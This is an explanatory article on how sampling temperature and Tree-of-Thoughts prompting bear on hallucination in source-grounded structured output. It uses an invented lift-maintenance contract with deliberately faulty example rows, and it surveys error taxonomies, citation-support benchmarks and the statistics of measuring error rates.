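# Sampling temperature, Tree-of-Thoughts prompting and hallucination in text tied to a source

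## What it means to generate text tied to a source

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned in training from a very large body of writing. Most people first used such models as chatbots that answer questions using what they learned in training. In much practical work, however, the user supplies a document, such as a contract or an interview transcript, and asks for output that the document must support. This is called grounded generation. Often the user also wants structured output, which has a fixed form with named fields, such as a table or a JSON file (JSON is a text format that other programs can read).

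Hallucination usually means output presented as true or sourced that the source does not support or, where the user gave no source, that the facts do not support. In a table of contract terms, it might be a quotation that appears nowhere in the contract. It might also be a genuine quotation placed beside an obligation from another clause, which is harder to spot. People who build such tables can easily adjust two things that might affect hallucination. The first is the temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters the writing. The second is the prompt, the text the model receives, which can include an instruction to work through the problem at length before answering.

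### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of a token as roughly four characters of English. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit.

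Krishnamurthy represents the prompt as the initial tokens of a sequence that the model continues. The model uses the tokens it has already produced in the same way as the tokens the user typed, so a mistake in the first row of a table becomes part of the text from which it predicts the second row. In ordinary generation, the model also can't revise a token once it has produced it. Krishnamurthy therefore describes hallucination as a kind of drift into fluent but unsupported text.

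The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. Salgado and colleagues give sizes from 32,000 tokens to claimed capacities in the millions, and warn that the earlier portions of the input drop out when it exceeds the window. Someone who uploads several dozen interview transcripts to a chat interface may get an analysis of only some of them without being told.

### With a source and without one

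Suppose someone asks a model how quickly a lift engineer must turn up after a breakdown, and supplies nothing else. Each token of the answer comes from

P(next token | question, answer so far).

Anything specific in the answer has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed. If the user pastes in the maintenance contract, the expression becomes

P(next token | question, contract, answer so far).

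Adding the contract changes only the model's input. The model still computes each token's probability with the same parameters as before. The contract makes some tokens far more probable, but nothing in the basic procedure forces any token of the answer to come from it. A model trained on thousands of service contracts with a 24-hour response time can still give some probability to "24" when the contract in the input has a different figure.

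Researchers measure the two situations separately. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) uses short factual questions to test what a model can recall from its parameters, without a search tool or document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar memory test and a test of whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and 30.6% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. A model's two scores can't be compared directly because the memory questions were chosen to be hard, but the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests, which is difficult to explain if both tests measure one underlying ability.

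Supplying a text does help with some tasks that models do badly from memory. An early OpenAI guide, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*, warned that models are prone to giving wrong answers when users ask about obscure topics or request quotes or web addresses. It recommended giving models reference text.

Grounded generation also has a stricter standard of correctness than answering from memory, because a statement must be in the source as well as true. For example, a statement that the contractor must carry liability insurance may be true of nearly every lift contract in the country, but it is a hallucination if the contract in question contains no such term.

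### A six-clause contract

The following maintenance contract, invented for illustration, is short enough to check by eye.

1. "Equipment" means the two passenger lifts at the Site.
2. The Contractor shall inspect the Equipment once in every calendar month.
3. The Contractor shall attend the Site within four hours of a reported breakdown.
4. The Contractor shall send the Client a written report within ten working days of each inspection.
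5. The Client shall pay each valid invoice within thirty days of receipt.
6. Either party may end this agreement by giving sixty days' written notice.

A model receives these clauses with an instruction to list every obligation in a table. Each row gives the obligation in plain words, the number of the clause that creates it, and a verbatim quote from that clause. Two correct rows look like this.

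| Obligation | Clause number | Verbatim quote |
|---|---|---|
| The Contractor must come to the site within four hours when someone reports a breakdown | 3 | "The Contractor shall attend the Site within four hours of a reported breakdown." |
| The Client must pay valid invoices within thirty days of receiving them | 5 | "The Client shall pay each valid invoice within thirty days of receipt." |

The full table has four rows, for clauses 2 to 5. Clause 1 only defines a word, and clause 6 gives both parties the right to leave if they give notice, but neither has to leave. The contract contains nothing about insurance, spare parts or interest on late payment.

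In each row, the model claims that the obligation exists, that it is in the numbered clause, and that the quoted words appear there exactly. A simple text search can confirm the last claim, but someone or something has to read both passages to check whether the quote supports the obligation.

### Where people do this

Clinical evidence reviews come closest to the contract table. A reviewer who wants to combine many trials has to extract the design, participants and results from every report. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes TrialMind, a system built for this. The reviewer names and describes each field, and the system fills it in from the full text of each study, with a pointer to the place in the source. The team checked the system's values by hand against 1,334 data points from the tables of published reviews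 (696 on study design, 353 on populations, 285 on results). Accuracy matters because the extracted numbers can feed directly into a pooled estimate of whether a treatment works.

Interview researchers do something similar when they "code" transcripts, or mark the passages where a theme comes up. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes having a model report whether each theme was present in a transcript, how often it came up, and which passages showed it. The model counted 43 to 44 mentions of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, while the published study counted 33. Because every count came with its quotes, a researcher could check the extra mentions and judge whether the model had overcounted or the humans had missed some.

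In hospitals, the source may be a conversation. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) is a study of a tool at Singapore General Hospital that transcribes consultations with speech recognition, then uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the transcript into a clinical note. The tool accepts conversations of up to about 96,000 words, including ones that mix languages. Because the note is a summary, many of its sentences will have no single matching sentence in the transcript, and deciding whether the source supports them takes judgment. The transcript is also machine-made, so if the speech recogniser gets the name of a drug wrong, the note can be faithful to the transcript but wrong about the patient.

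Requirements traceability is a software engineering version of the task that involves almost no prose. It means recording which part of a design, or which test, corresponds to which requirement. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) paired every source item with every target item and had models judge whether each pair was a true link. Because both items already exist, the model cannot invent one. It can err only by linking two items that do not correspond or by missing a true link.

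Writing tests for existing code is the opposite case, because the typical failure is invention. The source is the code base, and a test must call functions that exist and pass them the right kinds of input. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hallucinations in generated code typically appear as references to functions that do not exist. The study counted 39,980 hallucinated lines among 474,626 generated ones, about 8%. In *Context Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the trouble in industrial projects to information missing from the prompt. When they gave a model only the method under test, it often called other methods in the project with inputs that did not match their definitions, because those definitions, which are part of the source, were not in the prompt.

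### Temperature and ways of prompting

Sampling temperature, often written T, is a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws the next token. A low value concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens, while a high value gives unlikely ones a better chance. T=0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Model developers choose different defaults (Cohere uses 0.3), and many chat interfaces do not show the setting.

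A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the material but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples, which for the contract task might be two other short contracts, each with its finished table.

Several other techniques are meant to improve answers by having the model generate more text. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning steps before the answer. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most frequent one. Tree-of-Thoughts generates several candidates for the next reasoning step, has an evaluator (usually another call to a model) score them, and continues only from the best. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, list all three among the ways to improve a model's performance. Alturayeif and colleagues cite an earlier system that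 applied chain-of-thought and Tree-of-Thoughts to source-linked work, tracing requirements to regulations.

Developers build some of this into reasoning models by training them to produce long internal reasoning before they answer, even without a special prompt. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes these models as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting one.

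### Two pieces of common advice

Newcomers are most likely to be advised to set the temperature to zero. OpenAI recommends this for data extraction and other factual uses, though the same page cautions that randomness and truthfulness are different things. Boundary's *Reduce Hallucinations*, documentation for a tool that produces structured output, lists it first, "especially if extracting data verbatim". Cohere suggests 0.1 to 0.3 for tasks with a correct answer, and warns that a model at high temperature may not use the supplied context correctly. Salgado and colleagues favour a value at or near zero for applying codes to interviews. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) calls zero a common recommendation for anyone who wants repeatable output. Renze and Guven complained, however, that prompting guides rarely cite evidence for the temperatures they suggest.

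Greedy decoding is still appealing for exact quotes. The quote from clause 3 is about fifteen tokens long, and only one token is right at each position. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 each time and the software samples at random, the probability of copying the whole quote correctly is 0.99^15, or about 86%. For four quotes of that length, it falls to about 55%. Greedy decoding would copy all four perfectly, provided the right token is always the most probable one. If the most probable token after "within" is wrongly "24", greedy decoding will repeat that error on every run.

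The other advice is to make the model reason more. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, suggests reviewing a summary of the model's reasoning when an answer looks wrong. In the October 2025 version, Anthropic was more direct and told users to have Claude explain its reasoning step by step before giving a final answer, saying this can expose faulty logic or assumptions.

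The order of the fields in the contract table shows why this might work. The clause number comes before the quote, so a model that starts directly on the table generates the number before the words that would justify it. If it first goes through the clauses one by one, noting that clause 4 concerns reports and that clause 6 has "may" where the others have "shall", those observations are already in the text when it generates the number. Tree-of-Thoughts also lets the system discard a bad match before filling in the table. However, the notes are generated text too, and a false observation about clause 4 enters the later calculations just as a true one would.

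The two recommendations also conflict. Self-consistency needs answers that differ, and so does Anthropic's suggestion to run a prompt several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning sign. At a temperature of zero, the runs are nearly identical, which leaves little to vote on or compare. Tree-of-Thoughts can avoid the problem by requesting several different candidates within one response, but if it samples them separately, it also needs a temperature above zero. More exploration therefore often requires more randomness, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one made the difference.

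## The kinds of error and how they are classified

A row in the contract table can be wrong because the model put something real in the wrong place or because it made something up. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew a similar distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of systems that reduce a BBC news article to one sentence. Three annotators marked every stretch of each summary that the article did not support and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic.

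### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one article mentioned Sadiq Khan and the post of mayor of London, and a system called Khan a former mayor, which the article did not support. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source. Another system, for instance, gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations.

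*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. For example, if the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. Under the older definition, which depends on where the material came from, the same error would seem extrinsic if 2021 appears nowhere in the source.

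Extrinsic material can be true. The BBC journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material 73.1% of the time, presumably because journalists know things that are not in the article. But more than 90% of the summarising systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. In a contract table, it hardly matters whether extrinsic material is true, because even a true statement needs support from the contract.

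The larger difficulty with links is that every row makes a claim about the source itself. A reader cannot tell from an article that never mentions China whether the country has started vaccine trials, but can see that a six-clause contract has no clause 9. If a row attributes an invented insurance duty to clause 9, the duty is extrinsic as a statement about the contractor, but the contract contradicts the claim about clause 9. A misaligned link, which pairs a real passage with a statement it does not support, is also hard to classify. The obligation may be genuine and the quote exact, so neither contradicts the contract, and only the pairing is false.

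*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) moves the boundary again. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. It counts content the input does not support as intrinsic, so the invented clause, which is extrinsic for Ji and colleagues, becomes intrinsic. Its definition of extrinsic also mentions text that the input can neither support nor refute, so the clause arguably fits both categories. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition the paper uses.

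### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided errors by what they conflict with. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, or nobody can verify it against them. Their example is a model's statement that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the rest of the output, and it has three subtypes:

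- Instruction inconsistency means doing something other than what the user asked. A user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris.
- Context inconsistency means departing from the supplied material. The document puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency means that the output contradicts itself, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

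An answer can be factual without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. The paper argues that the factuality/faithfulness distinction confuses where an error comes from with how people judge it. Bang and colleagues object to calling factual errors hallucinations, because a model can faithfully repeat training data that is out of date.

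Neither objection matters much for grounded generation, where faithfulness is clearly the standard. But the scheme is too coarse here. An invented clause, a false quote, a wrong clause number and a wrong deadline are all context inconsistencies, though they need different checks and repairs.

The word "context" can also mislead anyone comparing studies. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "context-conflicting" for output that contradicts the model's own earlier text, and "input-conflicting" for output that departs from what the user supplied.

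### Six errors in the contract table

Each row below shows one error that a model could make when it fills in the table for the lift contract.

| Obligation | Clause number | Verbatim quote | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Contractor must hold liability insurance | 9 | "The Contractor shall maintain liability insurance." | Fabrication (clause) |
| The Contractor must come to the site within four hours when someone reports a breakdown | 3 | "The Contractor shall attend the Site promptly and within four hours." | Fabrication (quote) |
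| The Contractor must inspect the lifts every month | 4 | "The Contractor shall send the Client a written report within ten working days of each inspection." | Misaligned link |
| The Client must pay valid invoices within 14 days of receiving them | 5 | "The Client shall pay each valid invoice within thirty days of receipt." | Wrong value |
| (no row for the duty to send reports) | | | Omission |
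| `{"obligation": "The Client must pay` | (output stops) | | Format failure |

A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents something that is not in the source. The false quote in the second row is the less harmful of the two because the obligation and clause number are right, but a lawyer who pasted it into a letter would misquote the contract.

The misaligned link and the wrong value look alike because both rows pair a real quote with a statement it does not support, but the corrections differ. The monthly inspection is a real obligation linked to the wrong clause, so correcting that row means changing the clause. The payment row has the right clause but the wrong number. Because the number contradicts the quote beside it, a reader could catch this error without opening the contract.

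An omission leaves out something the task asked for, and a format failure is output that a program cannot read in the required form. Whether these count as hallucinations depends on the scheme. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Huang and colleagues' scheme to list eleven types, including omissions and format failures. The table shows where the definitions seem to place each of the six errors.

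| Error | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clause 9 | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Baseless information |
| False quote | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Baseless information |
| Clause 4 for inspections | Unclear | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Contradiction with input |
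| 14 days for thirty | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Contradiction with input |
| Missing obligation | Not covered | Instruction inconsistency | Not a hallucination | Information omission |
| Unreadable JSON | Not covered | Instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Task requirement inconsistency |

Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate problem, with the example of a model that explains only the first two of four steps for changing a tyre. There are good reasons to follow them. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of structured extraction, counts an omission when the source has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the correct entry is empty and the model fills it in. Fabrication feeds false information into whatever happens next, while omission loses true information. (Some studies of clinical notes also grade each error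 by its severity.)

Omissions can outnumber fabrications, so a study that counts only fabrications can miss most errors. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) is a dataset of structured records that a model extracted from hospital discharge summaries. When people checked a sample by hand, the main errors they found were 231 omissions and 157 incorrect attributes, such as a wrong dosage or category.

Readable output is weak evidence that the content is right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), six models never produced invalid JSON from text sources, while OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B produced invalid JSON in 659 of 5,000 records. Even among models whose output had the required fields and nesting more than 97% of the time, 17% to 31% of the individual values were wrong.

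### Does the source exist, is it relevant, and does it support the statement?

For output made of links, asking three questions about each citation is often more useful than choosing a label: whether the cited source exists, whether it is about the same subject as the statement, and whether it supports the statement.

The invented clause 9 fails on existence. The misaligned row passes on existence, because clause 4 is real, and on relevance, because clause 4 mentions inspections. It fails only on support, because clause 4 requires a report after each inspection but does not specify how often inspections must happen. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give a similar example from mathematics, in which a statement that the Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite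 sums.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the three levels separately for deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They gave 14 models 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences, matched them to their links and fetched the linked pages. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. The users supplied no documents, so the source for each statement was a page the agent had found.

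| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's statements had support, but someone who clicked on a few of its links would find working pages on the right subject and might well stop checking.

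Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, support for GPT-5.4's statements fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and support for Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The average of GPT-5.4's three scores would fall only from about 93% to 72%, which would make a 62-point drop in support look like a moderate decline in citation quality.

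The support figures are probably somewhat low. The judge failed a statement if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the link may not have been meant to cover. These choices would not obviously make the figures fall as searching increases, unless longer reports have more uncited sentences before each link.

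Relevance and support are also hard to separate in practice. When Leung and colleagues had six LLM judges label citations, the judges disagreed on 263 of 624 relevance decisions and 115 of 624 support decisions. They disagreed about relevance most often when the source was on topic but the claim was wrong.

A web link that does not open may be invented, or it may point to a page that has since been removed. To tell these apart, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links were once real pages.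 This ambiguity does not arise with a contract, because the whole source is available to check.

### Invented software packages

Computer code is convenient for studying fabrication because public registries list the packages that exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish code errors from code hallucinations. A code error is a bug in a program that refers only to real things, while a code hallucination introduces something that does not exist or cannot be true. Their test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A wrong boundary in a sorting routine could be fixed this way, so it is an error, while an import of a module nobody published is a hallucination.

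They then sort hallucinations in three ways. The first is by the kind of truth they violate, which separates mathematical impossibilities from things that do not exist yet. The second is by the stage at which a programmer's tools would catch the problem, if at all. The third is by the model's behaviour, such as fabricating confidently, or warning the user and then writing the code anyway.

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 trap questions and put them to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A trap question asks about something that does not exist, so any specific answer is a fabrication. One asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a made-up JavaScript package. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if it existed, including the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, which supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54%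 of the questions and refused to answer 31%.

| What the request named | Share of responses with a fabrication |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent JavaScript package (npm) | 94% |
| Nonexistent Rust package (crate) | 87% |
| Nonexistent C header file | 76% |
| Nonexistent Go module | 63% |
| Nonexistent Python package (PyPI) | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java interface | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

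These rates do not measure how often models introduce false names on their own in ordinary work, because the request already contained the false name and the model responded as if it were real. A similar request about a contract would ask for the deadline in clause 9 when no such deadline exists.

All but one of the models ran at a temperature of 0, so greedy decoding does not prevent this kind of fabrication. But without runs at other temperatures, the experiment can't show whether sampling makes such fabrication more or less common.

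A registry lookup takes little effort, but it does not catch every error. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the code used only real components, and the model attached the fictional name to it in a comment or explanation. One model also recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files. That package exists but does something unrelated, so a lookup would not flag it.

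### One rate for several kinds of error

Huang and colleagues state that a higher temperature increases the risk of hallucination because it makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear. This reasoning applies well to verbatim quotes, where one unlikely token makes the quote inaccurate. It applies less well to misaligned links, because when the most probable clause number is wrong, the model can produce the right one only at a temperature above zero. Tree-of-Thoughts might also help with some errors and not others, since comparing several candidate clauses could correct a bad match but would not help with an obligation that appears in none of them.

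Existing results show that rates of extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination can change separately. In Maynez and colleagues' study, a summariser that could copy words straight from the article had extrinsic hallucinations in 63.3% of its summaries, against 71.5% for the worst of the other three systems, a statistically significant difference. Its rate of intrinsic hallucinations was no lower (19.9% against 17.7%, a difference small enough to be chance). Copying kept some outside material out of the summaries but did not make the system better at representing what was in the article.

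Model size also has an uneven effect in Dasu and colleagues' data. Hallucination on impossible requests fell from 77% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 40% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages alone, it fell only from 100% to 85%. Tests on documents also suggest that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities.

Suppose a team extracts 100 obligations at a low temperature and gets 3 false quotes and 11 misaligned links, then repeats the work at a higher temperature and gets 9 false quotes and 5 misaligned links. The second set of results is easier to repair, because a text search finds false quotes but not misaligned links. If the team compared only the hallucination rates, which are both 14%, it would miss this difference.

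## How hallucination is counted

Comparing error rates at two temperatures requires deciding which rows count as wrong and what to divide the errors by. Either decision can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points.

### Matching text exactly

The check that takes the least compute is a program that compares strings. For the lift contract, it checks that each clause number is between 1 and 6 and searches the contract for each quote. The invented clause 9 fails the first test, and the quote containing "promptly" fails the second. The program gives the same result every time and needs very little compute, so a team can run it on every row.

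The comparison between quote and source needs some tolerance. If the contract came from a PDF with a line break in the middle of a sentence, a strict comparison will count an accurate quote of that sentence as fabricated. Removing line breaks and standardising punctuation first is harmless. But accepting any quote that matches 95% of the characters would let real errors through, because changing "four hours" to "five hours" in clause 3 alters only 3 of its 79 characters.

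Besides missing misaligned links, matching accepts very short quotes too easily. "The Contractor shall" appears in three of the six clauses, so finding it in the contract proves very little.

When the output is free text, matching tends to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers that use different words. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers both by text match and by meaning. On a set of factual questions without a source, prompting the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step raised its score from 30.3% to 36.6% by text match, and from 39.9% to 77.4% by meaning. For summaries of news articles, the one task in the study with a source, the prompt raised the text score from 22.1% to 23.3% but lowered the score by meaning from 91.8% to 91.1%.

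### Documents built from known facts

Most test builders start with real documents and pay people to work out the right answers. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts with the answers instead, using a method called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented facts, which for a lease include the parties, the dates, the rent, and which optional clauses it has and lacks. Templates then turn these records into documents that vary in style, section order and standard wording. No language model writes any of the text, so no model gains an advantage from being tested on its own prose.

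The documents also share characters. The sales agent who closed a lease appears under the same name in field reports and staff evaluations, which allows questions that span several documents. The program generates the questions from the same database, so every answer is known in advance.

There are twelve levels of question. Four ask for facts from a single document, such as the monthly rent, and six require combining documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The last two contain trap questions. One asks about a person or company that appears in no document, using a name from the unused part of the same list so that it sounds plausible. The other asks about something a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct answers to trap questions are "Unknown" and "N/A" or their equivalents.

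A program marks the answers against the database, allowing for differences in number formatting and in the order of lists. Roig reports four scores:

- Grounding is accuracy on the single-document questions.
- Fabrication is the error rate on the trap questions.
- Faithfulness is accuracy on both of those groups together.
- Aggregation is accuracy on the questions that combine documents. Roig does not count these errors as hallucinations, because many of them are failures of arithmetic or of search.

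The fabrication score means little without the grounding score, because a model that answered "Unknown" to every question would never fabricate. Roig's follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, uses RIKER to compare temperatures and also separately counts answers that reached the length limit.

The method gives fairly stable results. When Roig generated four sets of documents from the same settings, the overall accuracy of the two best models tested varied by only 1.5 points between sets, although the weakest model's varied by 6.1. The main limitation is that the task is far from real work. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents, which are messier than templates. RIKER also doesn't ask for quotes or clause numbers. If a model gives the rent from the wrong lease, the answer counts as a grounding failure, just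 as an invented rent would, so readers can't tell from the scores how many errors are misaligned links.

### Entailment checks

An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another. A model receives a premise (here, the quote) and a hypothesis (the obligation in plain words) and classifies the premise as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. Some systems use a small model trained only for this task, and others prompt a general language model.

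This catches errors that a text search misses, including the misaligned inspection row and the row that gives 14 days for payment beside a quote that says thirty.

But an entailment check between the two cells of a row passes the invented insurance clause, because the false quote "The Contractor shall maintain liability insurance" does support the false obligation. The two checks therefore work best together. The text search confirms that the quote is real, and the entailment check confirms that it supports the statement.

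Entailment checks can also reject correct rows, because the support for a statement is often spread across several parts of the source. Clause 2 requires monthly inspection of "the Equipment", and only clause 1 specifies that the Equipment is two lifts. A checker given only clause 2 could reasonably reject a row that lists an obligation to inspect the lifts. Using the whole contract as the premise solves this, but then a row with the wrong clause number passes, because the contract as a whole does entail the obligation.

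### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read the whole contract and the whole row, and apply written instructions about what counts as an error. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, chose one for their experiments because they considered judges more reliable than measures of word overlap. However, word overlap is a weak standard of comparison. Roig cites a catalogue of 12 biases in LLM judges, including favouring an answer because of its position, length or appeal to authority, or because the judge wrote it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* cites a company's blog post in which the scores of a popular judging toolkit had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings.

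Even an unbiased judge makes differences look smaller than they are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong rows and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. If 5% of the rows are really wrong, it will report

0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%.

If 10% are wrong, it will report 12.5%. The true error rate has doubled, but the reported one has risen by less than half.

That calculation assumes the judge has the same error rate in both conditions, which is doubtful when the conditions produce different kinds of text. If an elaborate prompt leads to longer explanations and the judge gives longer text better scores, the scores may show an improvement that does not exist. The usual precaution is to have people check a sample of the verdicts from each condition.

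### Human annotators

Reading every row against the contract is the slowest method, and researchers usually judge the other methods by it. People disagree too, so careful studies use at least two annotators and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators check 100 rows, each marks 10 as wrong, and only 5 of those are the same rows. They agree on 90 rows, but mostly because both accepted the 85 easy ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

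κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators each mark 10% of rows as hallucinated and agree on 90% of all rows, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Either annotator's marks would give an error rate of 10%, but the other annotator would have left half of those marked rows unmarked.

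Annotators also need the same source as the model. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) had two physicians independently record how many people each of 996 trials had randomised, and settle their differences by discussion. When the abstract left the number uncertain, the physicians consulted the full article, but the models saw only the abstract. For those trials, the answer key gives the true number, which the abstract may not support. This is reasonable for a study of accuracy, but it doesn't quite measure hallucination.

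### What to divide by

Suppose a team requests 100 rows at a low temperature and 100 at a high one, and some of the high-temperature output is too garbled to read.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rows requested | 100 | 100 |
| Readable rows | 100 | 70 |
| Readable rows that are wrong | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong, as a share of readable rows | 9% | 8.6% |
| Unusable or wrong, as a share of requested rows | 9% | 36% |

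The high temperature is very slightly better by the first percentage but four times worse by the second. Both percentages are correct. The first is the chance that a readable row is wrong, and the second is the chance that the team doesn't get what it asked for.

The first percentage is also hard to compare between temperatures, because the rows with readable output may not be typical. If the difficult clauses produce the garbled output, the remaining 70 rows are easier than the original 100. Windisch and colleagues suggest this may explain why accuracy among readable answers did not fall at the highest temperatures, even though format failures rose. They also counted "null" as unreadable, although the prompt told the model to return it when the abstract gave no information, so their count combines correctly formatted refusals with garbled output.

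Items can also be lost during judging. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) kept only 171 of 200 passages for a financial summary task and 154 of 200 images of handwritten cheques, because judging failed for the rest.

When a request is open-ended, the model decides how many rows to write. If it lists two of the lift contract's four obligations and gets both right, its error rate per row is zero, but it has missed half of what the user wanted. Studies of extraction therefore often report both precision (the share of output rows that are right) and recall (the share of rows that should be there and are). The error rate also depends on whether rows or tables are counted. If 9% of rows are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 31% of four-row tables contain at least one error. The rate per table may matter more to a lawyer who relies on whole tables.

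### How many rows are enough

Many comparisons between settings involve a few dozen errors at most. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a proportion p of n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × SE. With 5 errors in 100 rows, this gives 0.7% to 9.3%. The formula is inaccurate when there are so few errors, and a better one for small counts, the Wilson interval, gives about 2% to 11%. A team that saw 5 errors at one temperature and 9 at another would have learned very little about which was better.

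The number of rows needed to tell two rates apart grows quickly as they get closer. A standard formula, for a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For 5% against 10%, it gives about 430 rows per condition. For 5% against 7%, it gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

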